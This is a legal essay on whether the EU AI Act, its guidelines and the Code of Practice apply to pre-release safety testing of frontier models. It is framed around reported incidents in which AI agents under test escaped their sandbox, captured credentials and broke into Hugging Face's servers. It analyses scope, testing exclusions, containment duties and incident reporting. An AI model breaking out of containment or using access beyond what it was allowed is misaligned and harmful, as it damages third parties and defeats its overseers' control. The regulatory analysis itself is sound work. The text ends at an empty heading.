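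- Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the output of their AI system in the EU.

General-purpose models appear only in point (a), which covers only placing them on the market. A system can therefore come under the Act when a company starts using it in-house, but on a literal reading a model cannot. This matters because the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

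The European Commission's *Article 3*, a copy that predates the July 2026 amendments, defines "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A provider can place a model or system on the market without charging for it, as long as the supply is part of a commercial activity. Only systems can be put into service, and this must be for their "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

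Both definitions depend on supply and neither refers to harm, so damaging something in the EU does not by itself put a model on the EU market. The definition of "provider" also depends on supply, because it covers a body that develops a system or general-purpose model and then places it on the market, or puts the system into service. OpenAI is the provider of the models it sells in the EU, but it may not be the provider of a prototype that it never supplies to anyone.

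Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the wide range of tasks it can perform, but leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes the activity before release, and Article 3(63) means that the model under development is not yet a general-purpose AI model. The definition would therefore remain an obstacle even if Article 2(8) did not apply.

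The exception in Article 3(63) does not list testing, although Article 2(8) names it alongside research and development. Most tests before release would still count as development in the ordinary sense of the word, because developers alternate between training and testing, though one could argue from this omission that a test of dangerous capabilities falls outside the exception.

### The exclusions for testing and for science

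Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. This work must still comply with applicable EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions".

The second sentence seems to be a reminder that other European laws still apply to testing. It could also be read as bringing a test back under the Act when the test breaks one of those laws, as an escaped test may well do. That reading is less plausible, because it would be odd for the Act to exclude an activity in one sentence and, in the next, make every breach of EU law during that activity a breach of the Act.

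The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU dated 8 July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not Article 2(8). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion eight days later, so the unchanged wording is no evidence of what lawmakers think about escaped tests.

Under Recital 25, according to the text in the AI Act Explorer, the exclusion also covers "product-oriented" research, testing and development until the product is released. A company testing its next commercial model can therefore rely on it as much as a university can. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them.

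The exclusion covers testing "prior" to release, so it is unclear how it applies to a model that its developer never means to release. It could last for the model's whole life or never apply. Under either reading, the Act usually does not cover such a model, because a model that nobody supplies in the EU does not meet the conditions of Article 2(1).

Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models, and their output, if they are specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Unlike the testing exclusion, this one continues after the system goes into service and has no exception for real-world testing. A research prototype that qualified would therefore stay outside the Act even if it escaped.

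Few frontier models are likely to qualify for the scientific research exemption. Pistillo takes "specifically" and "sole" to mean that the developer must have built the model for science and used it for nothing else. The Act does not define scientific research, so he draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can extend to a pilot plant or full production.

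The comparison would put small experimental AI models on the scientific side. Pistillo's examples are models that researchers train to show a particular failure or to study how a model's internal computations work. Work that improves capabilities, products or the training process would count as product-oriented. He acknowledges problems with the comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, the GDPR describes scientific research without mentioning scale, and a discovery made for its own sake may later go into a commercial model.

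The research model in the July test fits this exclusion poorly. OpenAI trained it for persistence and collaboration, which are useful in a product. Calling it a research prototype does not establish that science was its only purpose. If the exclusion also requires "controlled conditions", as REACH does, the model's escape is another reason to doubt that the exclusion applies.

Recital 109 seems broader than Article 2(6), because it would exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research. Because of the "or", a company could claim the exemption for a commercial model merely by using it in a scientific project. Pistillo rejects this reading because Article 2(6) requires both development and deployment for science, and the EU's Court of Justice does not allow a recital to depart from the article it explains.

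### Whether an escape is "testing in real-world conditions"

The most obvious argument for applying the Act to an escaped test is the third sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion protects laboratory work, and agents running commands on another company's servers are operating in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German news report, mentions this exception but adds that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to the incidents.

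Article 3(57) defines "testing in real-world conditions" to cover only temporary tests of an AI system, outside a laboratory or simulation, for the use its provider intends. The tester must be trying to gather reliable data and to assess whether the system conforms to the Act.

The July test met some of these conditions. An agent with a command line and other tools is an AI system, the test was temporary, and after the escape the activity took place outside the simulated environment. Showing that the agents were being tested for their intended purpose is much harder. No provider's documentation would list breaking into Hugging Face as an intended use. Even if a general agent's purpose is described more broadly, as completing whatever computing task it receives, attacking Hugging Face was not part of the task.

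A greater difficulty is that the test must aim to collect data and to verify that a system conforms to the Act. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do inside a sandbox. It did not set out to do either of those things on Hugging Face's servers. A developer that loses control of a test has neither aim for the part it no longer controls.

The related rules suggest that the drafters had field trials in mind. Under Article 60, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, providers of certain high-risk systems may test them in real-world conditions if they follow a plan, which must describe the trial's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for guarantees that include participants' informed consent. Recital 25 explains the testing exclusion and preserves these provisions. The third sentence of Article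 2(8) therefore seems designed to stop companies from avoiding these conditions by calling a field trial pre-release testing.

On this reading, a developer that plans a trial and obtains consent has duties under the Act, but one whose test breaks into a stranger's computers may have none. A court could avoid this uncomfortable result by giving the words in Article 2(8) their ordinary meaning. But the definitions in Article 3 apply throughout the Act, and a court would need a strong reason to set one aside.

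Under the end of the definition, a real-world test does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions of Article 57 (on supervised test schemes called regulatory sandboxes) or Article 60. An escaped test meets neither set of conditions. Failing them does not by itself mean that the system has reached the market, because the definition of placing on the market still requires supply.

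The argument is stronger when the developer deliberately connects a test to the open internet. The agents on DseWiki reportedly had permission to use the web, so whoever ran them had chosen conditions that were partly real. Even then, the argument would succeed only if the developer was checking conformity with the Act. Success would remove the exclusion, but it would not place the model on the EU market or change the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

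### What the Commission official's view would need

The unnamed Commission official argued more directly, from the effect of the escape on the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official in Italian as saying that the Act "becomes applicable" in such a case. The outlet calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

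Article 2 has no rule of this kind. The closest wording is in Article 3(65), whose definition of systemic risk refers to a significant impact on the EU market. But that definition describes a risk that providers of covered models must manage, and does not determine which models are covered.

Other parts of Article 2(1) do little to bring this case under the Act. Hugging Face neither received the models from OpenAI nor chose to use them, so the intrusion was not a supply. Point (c) applies where an AI system's output is used in the EU. An attack on a server might count as output, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes outputs that influence "virtual environments", but the victim of an attack does not use it in any normal sense. Point (c) also refers only to systems, so it would not by itself make the duties on models apply.

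A better argument for the official's conclusion is that the Act already covered the models before they escaped, because OpenAI had released them or put them to work internally. The escape would then be evidence that OpenAI had failed to control a risk, not the event that made the Act apply. This fits the Commission's statement that the duties last for a model's entire life. It also makes each model's status before the test matter more than the damage afterwards.

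### Internal deployment as a way in

Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* gives the fullest argument that a model can come under the Act before its public release. It begins with AI systems, arguing that a developer puts an internal system into service when it gives its EU staff access. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, and Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making it available, as in other EU product law. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. If the developer meant the system for internal work, that work is its intended purpose.

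Pistillo considers two ways the Act might cover internal use of models. The first is to read "placing on the market" widely enough to include use in the provider's own business. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods "in a business related context". The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. The Commission may have had this reading in mind when it told MLex that internal use, including tests, might count. Pistillo has doubts about it because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

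Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A frontier model needs tools, data and permissions to be useful inside a company, so employees will nearly always use it as part of a system. He adds that it would be strange if the Act covered in-house systems built on weaker models but left out those built on the most capable ones.

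Pistillo reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external, so testing in that period does not trigger the Act. He leaves open which parts of planning, pre-training and post-training the exclusion includes. On his reading, it would end once staff in the EU started using the system for work. If staff in the EU used the Claude Opus 4.6 snapshots that Anthropic deployed internally, the exclusion would not cover later tests of those snapshots, even before the public release.

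The strongest objection comes from the next sentence of Recital 97. It states that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the rights of natural persons are not affected. An in-house model that drafts memos or helps with exploratory research might satisfy both conditions. Pistillo quotes the recital's sentence in a footnote but does not answer the objection at length.

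In the official text published by the Council of the EU, the recital follows the exemption for internal processes by saying that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A developer would therefore struggle to rely on that exemption for such a model. But this rule applies only to general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them, and the recital excludes from that definition models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The most natural reading is that the Act covers a frontier model doing ordinary business work in-house, but not one that the company is only developing.

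It is less clear whether the Act covers internal AI research. The exclusion in Article 3(63) applies to models "used for" research and development, and does not say this must be their "sole" purpose. Read literally, it could include a model that employees use to design its successor, the internal use that most concerns Pistillo. He would answer with Recital 25, under which other AI systems used for research remain subject to the Act. But that recital is about AI systems, and the disputed duties apply to models.

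The rule that integrating a model counts as placing it on the market also appears only in a recital, Recital 97. Pistillo rejects a generous reading of Recital 109 because recitals have limited force, and his opponents can make the same argument against his reliance on Recital 97. He cites case law under which a recital may "cast light on" the meaning of a rule. They would reply that Recital 97 goes further, because it makes models subject to the Act through in-house use, which Article 2(1) does only for systems. The case for covering internal systems is fairly strong because it rests on the definition of putting into service. The case for covering the models inside them is weaker because it depends on the recital, and no court has yet decided the point.

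### Tests run wholly in the United States

If a company's American staff test an unreleased model on American servers, and nobody in the EU uses the model or its output, none of the three entries in Article 2(1) applies. The company has not supplied the model on the EU market or put a system into service there, and it has no deployer in the EU. The test would be outside the Act even without Article 2(8).

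Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, and non-European providers must appoint a representative in the EU, according to a news report on Webull. But the Act can apply to a company's products without applying to everything the company does. For example, OpenAI's duties for a model it sells in Europe do not automatically extend to one it keeps in California.

Where staff work may determine whether the Act applies. Pistillo describes a foreign developer that makes an internal coding agent available to employees worldwide. If some of them are in the EU, the company could be a deployer there, wherever it built the agent. Point (c) could apply in his second example, where a company runs an AI research system abroad and sends the results to European colleagues, who use them. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

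The same reasoning might apply to a test if, for example, a safety team in the EU used the agents' output in its own work. But the testing exclusion would still apply if the developer had not yet deployed the system. The servers' location is not among the criteria in Article 2(1).

Harming a person or company in the EU does not make a foreign company a provider there. Someone could argue from Article 2(1)(g), which lists "affected persons that are located in the Union", that an escaped test comes under the Act as soon as it harms one of them. But that entry brings the affected person within the Act, and if it also made the foreign company a provider in the EU, most of the conditions in points (a) to (c) would be unnecessary. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. For the Act's scope, it may be more useful to know whether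 anyone in the EU was already using the models.

### The four test situations

The exclusion applies most clearly to a sealed test of an unreleased model on made-up data. Article 2(8) excludes the activity and Article 3(63) excludes the model. The exclusion might not apply if staff in the EU already use the model for work. The developer could then argue that the test set-up is a separate system that it has never put into service. This argument would be reasonable for the system but weaker for the model, because staff are already using the same model that is being tested.

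Testing an unreleased model on real people's data leads to the same result under the AI Act. The environment is still simulated, even if the emails in the sealed sandbox are real. Article 2(7) confirms that data-protection law still applies. Personal data could also matter if the model was already in internal use and the company relied on the exemption for purely internal processes. The company would have to show that its use did not affect people's rights, which is harder when it is feeding their emails to a model that writes fraudulent messages.

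The official's view and the text of the Act differ most when a test of an unreleased model escapes containment. The developer has the stronger case under the text, because an accident is not a supply and probably not real-world testing either. The Commission's best chance of applying the Act is to prove that the model had already been deployed internally in the EU. A small number of OpenAI employees had used the research model for internal research, but the published accounts do not specify where they worked. Even if some worked in the EU, OpenAI could argue that research use keeps the model within the exception in Article 3(63).

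The AI Act's exclusion for testing covers only what happens before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection for an escaped test of a released model with safeguards relaxed. The exclusion can also end during a test. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol while the July test was under way. If the release included the EU from the start, the test of that model was outside the Act for about two days and could have been inside it by the time of the intrusion. OpenAI could still argue that the version without its usual safeguards was not the model it had released, in which case the exclusion might continue to apply.

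## Whether duties on general-purpose models extend to their testing

Once a frontier model is on the EU market, its developer can no longer rely on the exclusion for testing and must meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties in Article 55(1) as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The Commission believes these duties begin months before release.

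### The lifecycle argument

The Act gives the Commission some support. Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its placing on the market or use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It also calls for measures throughout the model's lifecycle, as Recital 115 does for cybersecurity.

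The EU AI Act does not define "lifecycle". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start it at the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general capabilities and may follow smaller experimental runs. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. On this view, the duties cover a model that is still being trained, and they apply even when a contractor does the testing.

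### Whether guidelines can extend duties past the exclusion

The guidelines cannot override the Act's testing exclusion. The European Commission acknowledges that they do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them may have to defend its own reading in court.

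The guidelines state that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the criteria for systemic risk, which can happen during training. But they define a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and they quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which has an exception for research and development before release. Their discussion of the lifecycle does not explain how a model can fall within that exception and still be subject to the duties.

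Article 52 of the Act gives the Commission's position stronger support. It requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the compute threshold, and according to Recital 112, providers can know this before training ends. This rule would make little sense if no duty could arise before release. But a duty to notify is much lighter than the duties in Article 55, and lawmakers may have wanted early warning of a model without regulating its development.

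Recital 97 supports the opposite view, because it provides that the duties on general-purpose models should apply "once" the models are on the market. Pistillo distinguishes the question of whether internal deployment brings a model under the Act from the question of what a provider must do before publicly releasing a model the Act already covers. He cites Article 55 as an example of these pre-release duties. The distinction is useful, but it does not show how the Act comes to cover a model that has never been deployed.

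Both sets of provisions make sense if pre-release evaluation is a condition of entering the market, because the exclusion still applies and Recital 114 still has a purpose. A carmaker that must crash-test a car before selling it need not test a prototype it scraps. Similarly, a developer that releases a model in the EU would have to show that it had evaluated the model and dealt with the risks of its development, but it would have no duties under Article 55 for a model it never released.

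The market-entry reading fits Article 55(1)(b) less well. A developer cannot mitigate the risks of development after development has ended, and cancelling a model does not undo harm its tests have already caused. The lifecycle reading serves the purpose of the duty better, but the market-entry reading is easier to reconcile with the Act's articles. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

### What the AI Office learns before release

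Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run. They have two weeks to notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold, and should otherwise keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life.

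Under the guidelines, the notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and describe how the company calculated it. It need not list planned tests, describe the sandbox or give the results of earlier evaluations.

A company that contests the classification has to disclose more about its model. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. Its duties continue while the Commission reviews its case. The company cannot avoid the classification by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk. The classification therefore concerns what a model could do without its safeguards, which is also what a test with relaxed safeguards measures.

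The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Under these, a signatory must also write a "Framework" describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

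Suppose a signatory plans a large training run in January and releases the resulting model in October. By March, the AI Office could have the compute estimate and the Framework. The Framework explains how the company chooses when to run evaluations and what level of risk it accepts. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The detailed report on the new model is normally due in October. It might include a test that went wrong in June, but the AI Office would read about it four months later.

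### What the Code requires and when

The commitments on testing begin at different times.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Light evaluations at chosen points, and rigorous ones as part of a full risk assessment | Light evaluations during development; the full assessment before release at the latest |
| Decision to proceed | Continue developing, supplying or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable | During development |
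| Safeguards | Protections suited to how the company will release the model, such as refusals and filters | Along the entire lifecycle |
| Security | Protection against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, including by the model itself | Along the entire lifecycle, in stages as capabilities grow |
| Model Report | Evaluation results, reasons for accepting the risks, and how the company uses the model | By release, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days; updated afterwards |

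The decision whether to proceed is the most demanding of these duties for a company still testing its model. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to act before going further if a model's risks are unacceptable or are likely to become so soon. It lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that every signatory must consider. Its possible sources of risk include three that were present in July: a tendency to act without regard to legal duties, "colluding" with other AI systems, and poor infrastructure security.

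A signatory must also consider near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the agents' capture of administrator credentials on 26 June was a near miss, OpenAI should have considered it when assessing the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol before the release on 9 July. The AI Office would need to ask whether OpenAI did so, and whether OpenAI made a new decision on the risks before resuming cyber evaluations on 7 July.

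This commitment is somewhat circular, because a company often has to test a model to find out whether its risks are acceptable, and testing is part of development. The Code does not specify how much a company must know before running its first dangerous test. A company could sensibly start with weaker tools and no network access, then add stronger tools and network access as results come in, but the Code leaves this choice to the company.

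The Code also covers use inside the company. Its commitment on whether to proceed with a model applies to the model's "use", which includes use by the signatory itself. The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. The AI Office could therefore learn about a helpful-only version that staff use, though for a new model normally only at release.

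Soares confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. Article 55 binds all three companies for any model the Act covers, but Meta would have to show its compliance another way. CSET describes a presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

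The Code also cannot extend the Act's scope. It defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict (Samwald et al.). If an unreleased prototype is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, a court would probably not hold that the Code makes it one. The company has still made a public commitment about models it is developing, and breaking it would harm the company's credibility with the AI Office even if it did not break the law.

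### When a new version is the same model

The guidelines and the Code both indicate that a released model with its safeguards removed is still the model on the market, a question the last section left open. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, because techniques such as merging or compressing models make narrower boundaries hard to draw. Under the Code, one model may have many versions with different tools or safeguards, and companies must include versions with few or no safeguards when they assess systemic risk.

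A new checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is therefore the same model if it comes from the same pre-training run. A successor with its own large pre-training run is a new model. Names don't reliably show whether two models are the same, because a company can sell two versions of one model under different names or give similar names to models from separate runs.

Lawyers disagree about how firm this rule is. The law firm Orrick's note *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that later development by the original provider is "never a new model". *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, advises both providers and companies that adapt models to consider whether a significant change has created a new one. It cites cases in which a small amount of fine-tuning quickly and materially changed a model's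 capabilities.

Orrick's reading is closer to the guidelines, which apply a test of significant change only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The other reading still reflects a reasonable worry, because a model can become much more dangerous without a new pre-training run. The Code addresses this by requiring a new assessment when capabilities change materially, without treating the result as a new model.

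The protections that OpenAI removed from GPT-5.6 Sol for the July test were all separate from the model itself, so the tested version was very probably the same model that OpenAI released on 9 July. Releasing a model through a chatbot or a programming interface counts as placing it on the market if the release includes the EU, and Freshfields, another law firm, lists both among the Commission's examples. If the release included the EU and the model was above the compute threshold, Article 55 applied to it from 9 July on either reading. On the lifecycle reading, it already applied during the two days of testing before the release.

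The research model is much harder to classify. OpenAI called it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether the two came from the same pre-training run. If they did, they count as one model under the guidelines, and OpenAI would have placed the research model on the market by releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it never meant outsiders to use the research model. If they came from separate runs, the research model was a different model that never reached the public, and its status would depend on the lifecycle reading or on whether staff in the EU had used it in their work.

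Most of the agents in the attack used the research model, so how OpenAI trained that model may matter more to the legal case than what the agents did. The AI Office should be able to find out how it was trained. If it had its own pre-training run, OpenAI could argue that it was never a general-purpose AI model under the Act and that no notice was due.

The same question arises for the model that regained access to OpenAI's package store on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, and if the two shared a pre-training run, they were one model under the guidelines, even though their post-training differed.

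The Commission's broad definition of a model can also help a developer. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Commission's definition, a company that builds a much more capable version on an old pre-training run could claim this extra time for the new version, though the Commission would probably resist.

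### Adversarial testing without a containment standard

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to carry out and document adversarial testing. For the most capable models, this means giving the model tools and testing whether it can break into computers or evade control. Neither Article 55 nor the Code sets an explicit standard for preventing such a test from reaching other people's computers.

The nearest provision, in the Code's appendix on evaluations, requires companies to protect tests that use model versions with few safeguards. Samwald and colleagues refer there to risks to "model security", so the wording is mainly about protecting the model from theft or misuse, although a regulator could argue that appropriate measures for a hacking test include containing it. The appendix also applies only to evaluations in the full risk assessment, not to the lighter ones that companies run during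 development.

The Code mentions sandboxes once, in its rules on insider threats, which count AI models as possible insiders. Companies are to use virtual machines and other forms of isolation to reduce the risk that a model copies its own parameters, the numerical values it learned in training, to an outside location. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, but the published accounts do not describe them taking model parameters. A company could therefore follow the wording of this rule and still have an incident like the one in July.

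Signatories are also to prevent unauthorised network access, update software, install tools that detect suspicious activity and keep a team to respond to alerts, all of which would help indirectly. But these measures are meant, like Article 55(1)(d), to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A detection tool is also of little use if nobody has to stop the test when it raises an alert, and OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June.

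The rules on the quality of evaluations lead to more realistic tests. Companies must match the skills of likely attackers, give the model the tools it will have in use, and show that their results hold outside the test environment. These requirements are sensible because an unrealistic test can miss a dangerous capability. They also make containment harder, since a realistic hacking test needs capable agents, working tools and something that resembles a network.

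Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of independent external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. This protects the evaluators from interference, but it could also prevent the developer from seeing that its model is leaving a contractor's sandbox.

Article 55(1)(b) can still be read to require providers to contain their tests, because it requires them to mitigate risks stemming from development, and an agent that attacks other companies during a test is such a risk. The provider could reply that the risk was not systemic, because the Act's definition requires a significant impact on the EU market and effects that can spread at scale. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the July agents reached little customer data. But the definition also includes reasonably foreseeable effects, and Hugging Face distributes models and data to very many developers.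 If the agents had tampered with those files, the damage could have spread widely.

The Commission can therefore argue that poor containment breaches Article 55, but it has no specific rule to cite. It would have to show that the provider's overall management of systemic risk was inadequate. The warnings before July make that easier to prove for OpenAI than for a company whose first escape came without warning.

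### The four test situations

A developer that runs a sealed test of an unreleased model on made-up data is doing what Recital 114 calls for. On the lifecycle reading, the test is part of the developer's continuing duty to assess risk, while on the market-entry reading, the results matter once the developer decides to release the model. On either reading, the developer is unlikely to breach Article 55 merely by relaxing safeguards for the test.

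Using real people's data changes little under these rules. The Code mentions privacy and data protection as examples of risks that signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks. But using a few thousand real emails in a sandbox that stays secure is unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market. Data-protection law is much more relevant to this test.

If a test of an unreleased model escapes containment and a court adopts the lifecycle reading, the developer may have breached Article 55 by failing to mitigate a risk of development. Under the market-entry reading, the developer would have to account for the failure only if it later released the model in the EU. The duties could still apply before release if the model shared a pre-training run with one already on the market, or if internal deployment had brought it under the Act.

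If a released model escapes during a test with its safeguards relaxed, Article 55 applies on both readings, because removing classifiers does not create a new model. Running the test in California should not change this, since the duties concern a model that the developer supplies in the EU and the risks of developing it. The developer's best defence is to show that it took reasonable precautions or that the risk was never systemic.

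## Reporting an escaped test and the AI Office's powers

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Regulators therefore had little experience to draw on when the 2026 incidents occurred.

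### What counts as a serious incident

The provider must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The report goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

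Article 55(1)(c) does not require the provider to tell the victim or the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked for comment. That delay would not in itself breach Article 55 if the AI Office had known.

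Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several listed harms (reproduced in DLA Piper, 2025). The Code of Practice sets a reporting deadline for each listed harm and adds one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

| Harm | In Article 3(49)? | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
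| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | Yes | 15 days |
| Infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |

These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its tests badly gets a later deadline. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. For a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, the only deadline is "without undue delay".

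Early reports are useful even when they are incomplete. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, according to Fischer and Presta, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Article 3(49) does not explicitly require the harm to occur in the EU, so an incident in Australia could in principle be reportable if the model is on the EU market.

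DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of the terms in the definition of "serious incident" as vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains some of them, but it was written for high-risk systems, which have their own reporting rules. The guidance describes reporting partly as an early warning system. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the factors for deciding whether harm to property is serious include how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is.

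Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence. Harm can also build up from many interactions, none of them serious alone. On DseWiki, for example, thousands of agents made thousands of small edits, most of which would be trivial on their own.

### An incident of a system, a duty on the model's provider

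The Act defines a "serious incident" by reference to an AI system, but Article 55 places the duty to report one on providers of models. A provider could argue that a model without tools or an interface cannot have a serious incident. That argument would be of little use after an escaped test, because a model needs tools to reach another company's computers, and a model with tools is an AI system.

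Recital 115 calls for a report when the "development or use" of a general-purpose model causes a serious incident, which suggests that the drafters expected some incidents to happen before release. The recital cannot widen the Act's scope, but it makes it hard to argue that an incident is exempt merely because it happened during a test.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare article, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), however, argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have had to report the incident, and Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear. Fischer and Presta link to the Lawfare article for the argument that the definition of a serious incident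 would not cover the attack, although the article's subtitle describes the incident as reportable.

For the intrusion to have been reportable, three things must be true:

1. At least one of the models was subject to Article 55 at the time.
2. That model contributed to the harm.
3. The harm is on the list in Article 3(49), or the list includes serious cybersecurity breaches.

GPT-5.6 Sol probably meets the first condition, because OpenAI had released it two days before the intrusion. The research model's status is uncertain.

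The second condition probably also holds, because the few agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion. The definition includes indirect causes, so OpenAI could not easily avoid the condition by arguing that the research model carried out most of the intrusion.

The case for the third condition is the weakest. Nobody died or was injured. Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, it shut the agents out within days, and the published accounts do not describe an irreversible disruption. The agents took private code and credentials and compromised servers, but the Act does not specify whether data is property, and a company can replace credentials and rebuild servers.

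Infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights is a more promising ground. The GDPR protects the right to data protection, and the credentials and search records that the agents reached may have included personal data. Apart from death, the other harms in the definition must be serious, but it doesn't require this of an infringement, so a small one might be enough. OpenAI could reply that this would turn almost any data breach involving an AI system into a serious incident, and a court might require something graver. Someone would also have to show that a duty had been broken, not only that the agents had seen personal data.

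The Commission's guidance offers a simpler route. Fischer and Presta note that it treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, though it is not binding. The July intrusion was clearly such a breach. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI has also accepted a five-day deadline for reporting these breaches.

The conclusion in Lawfare is therefore well founded if the Commission's guidance is right. If a court kept strictly to Article 3(49), the conclusion would depend largely on whether the intrusion infringed data-protection law, which is not clear from the public accounts.

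The doubt about later incidents is easier to accept, because small changes to the July facts could remove the duty to report. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol a week later, or had tested only the research model, it might have owed no report for the same damage. An attack on a company with no personal data on its servers would also be harder to fit into the definition. The duty would then depend on the release date or on what data the attacked company stored, and neither has much to do with how dangerous the escape was.

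### What the AI Office learned about three incidents

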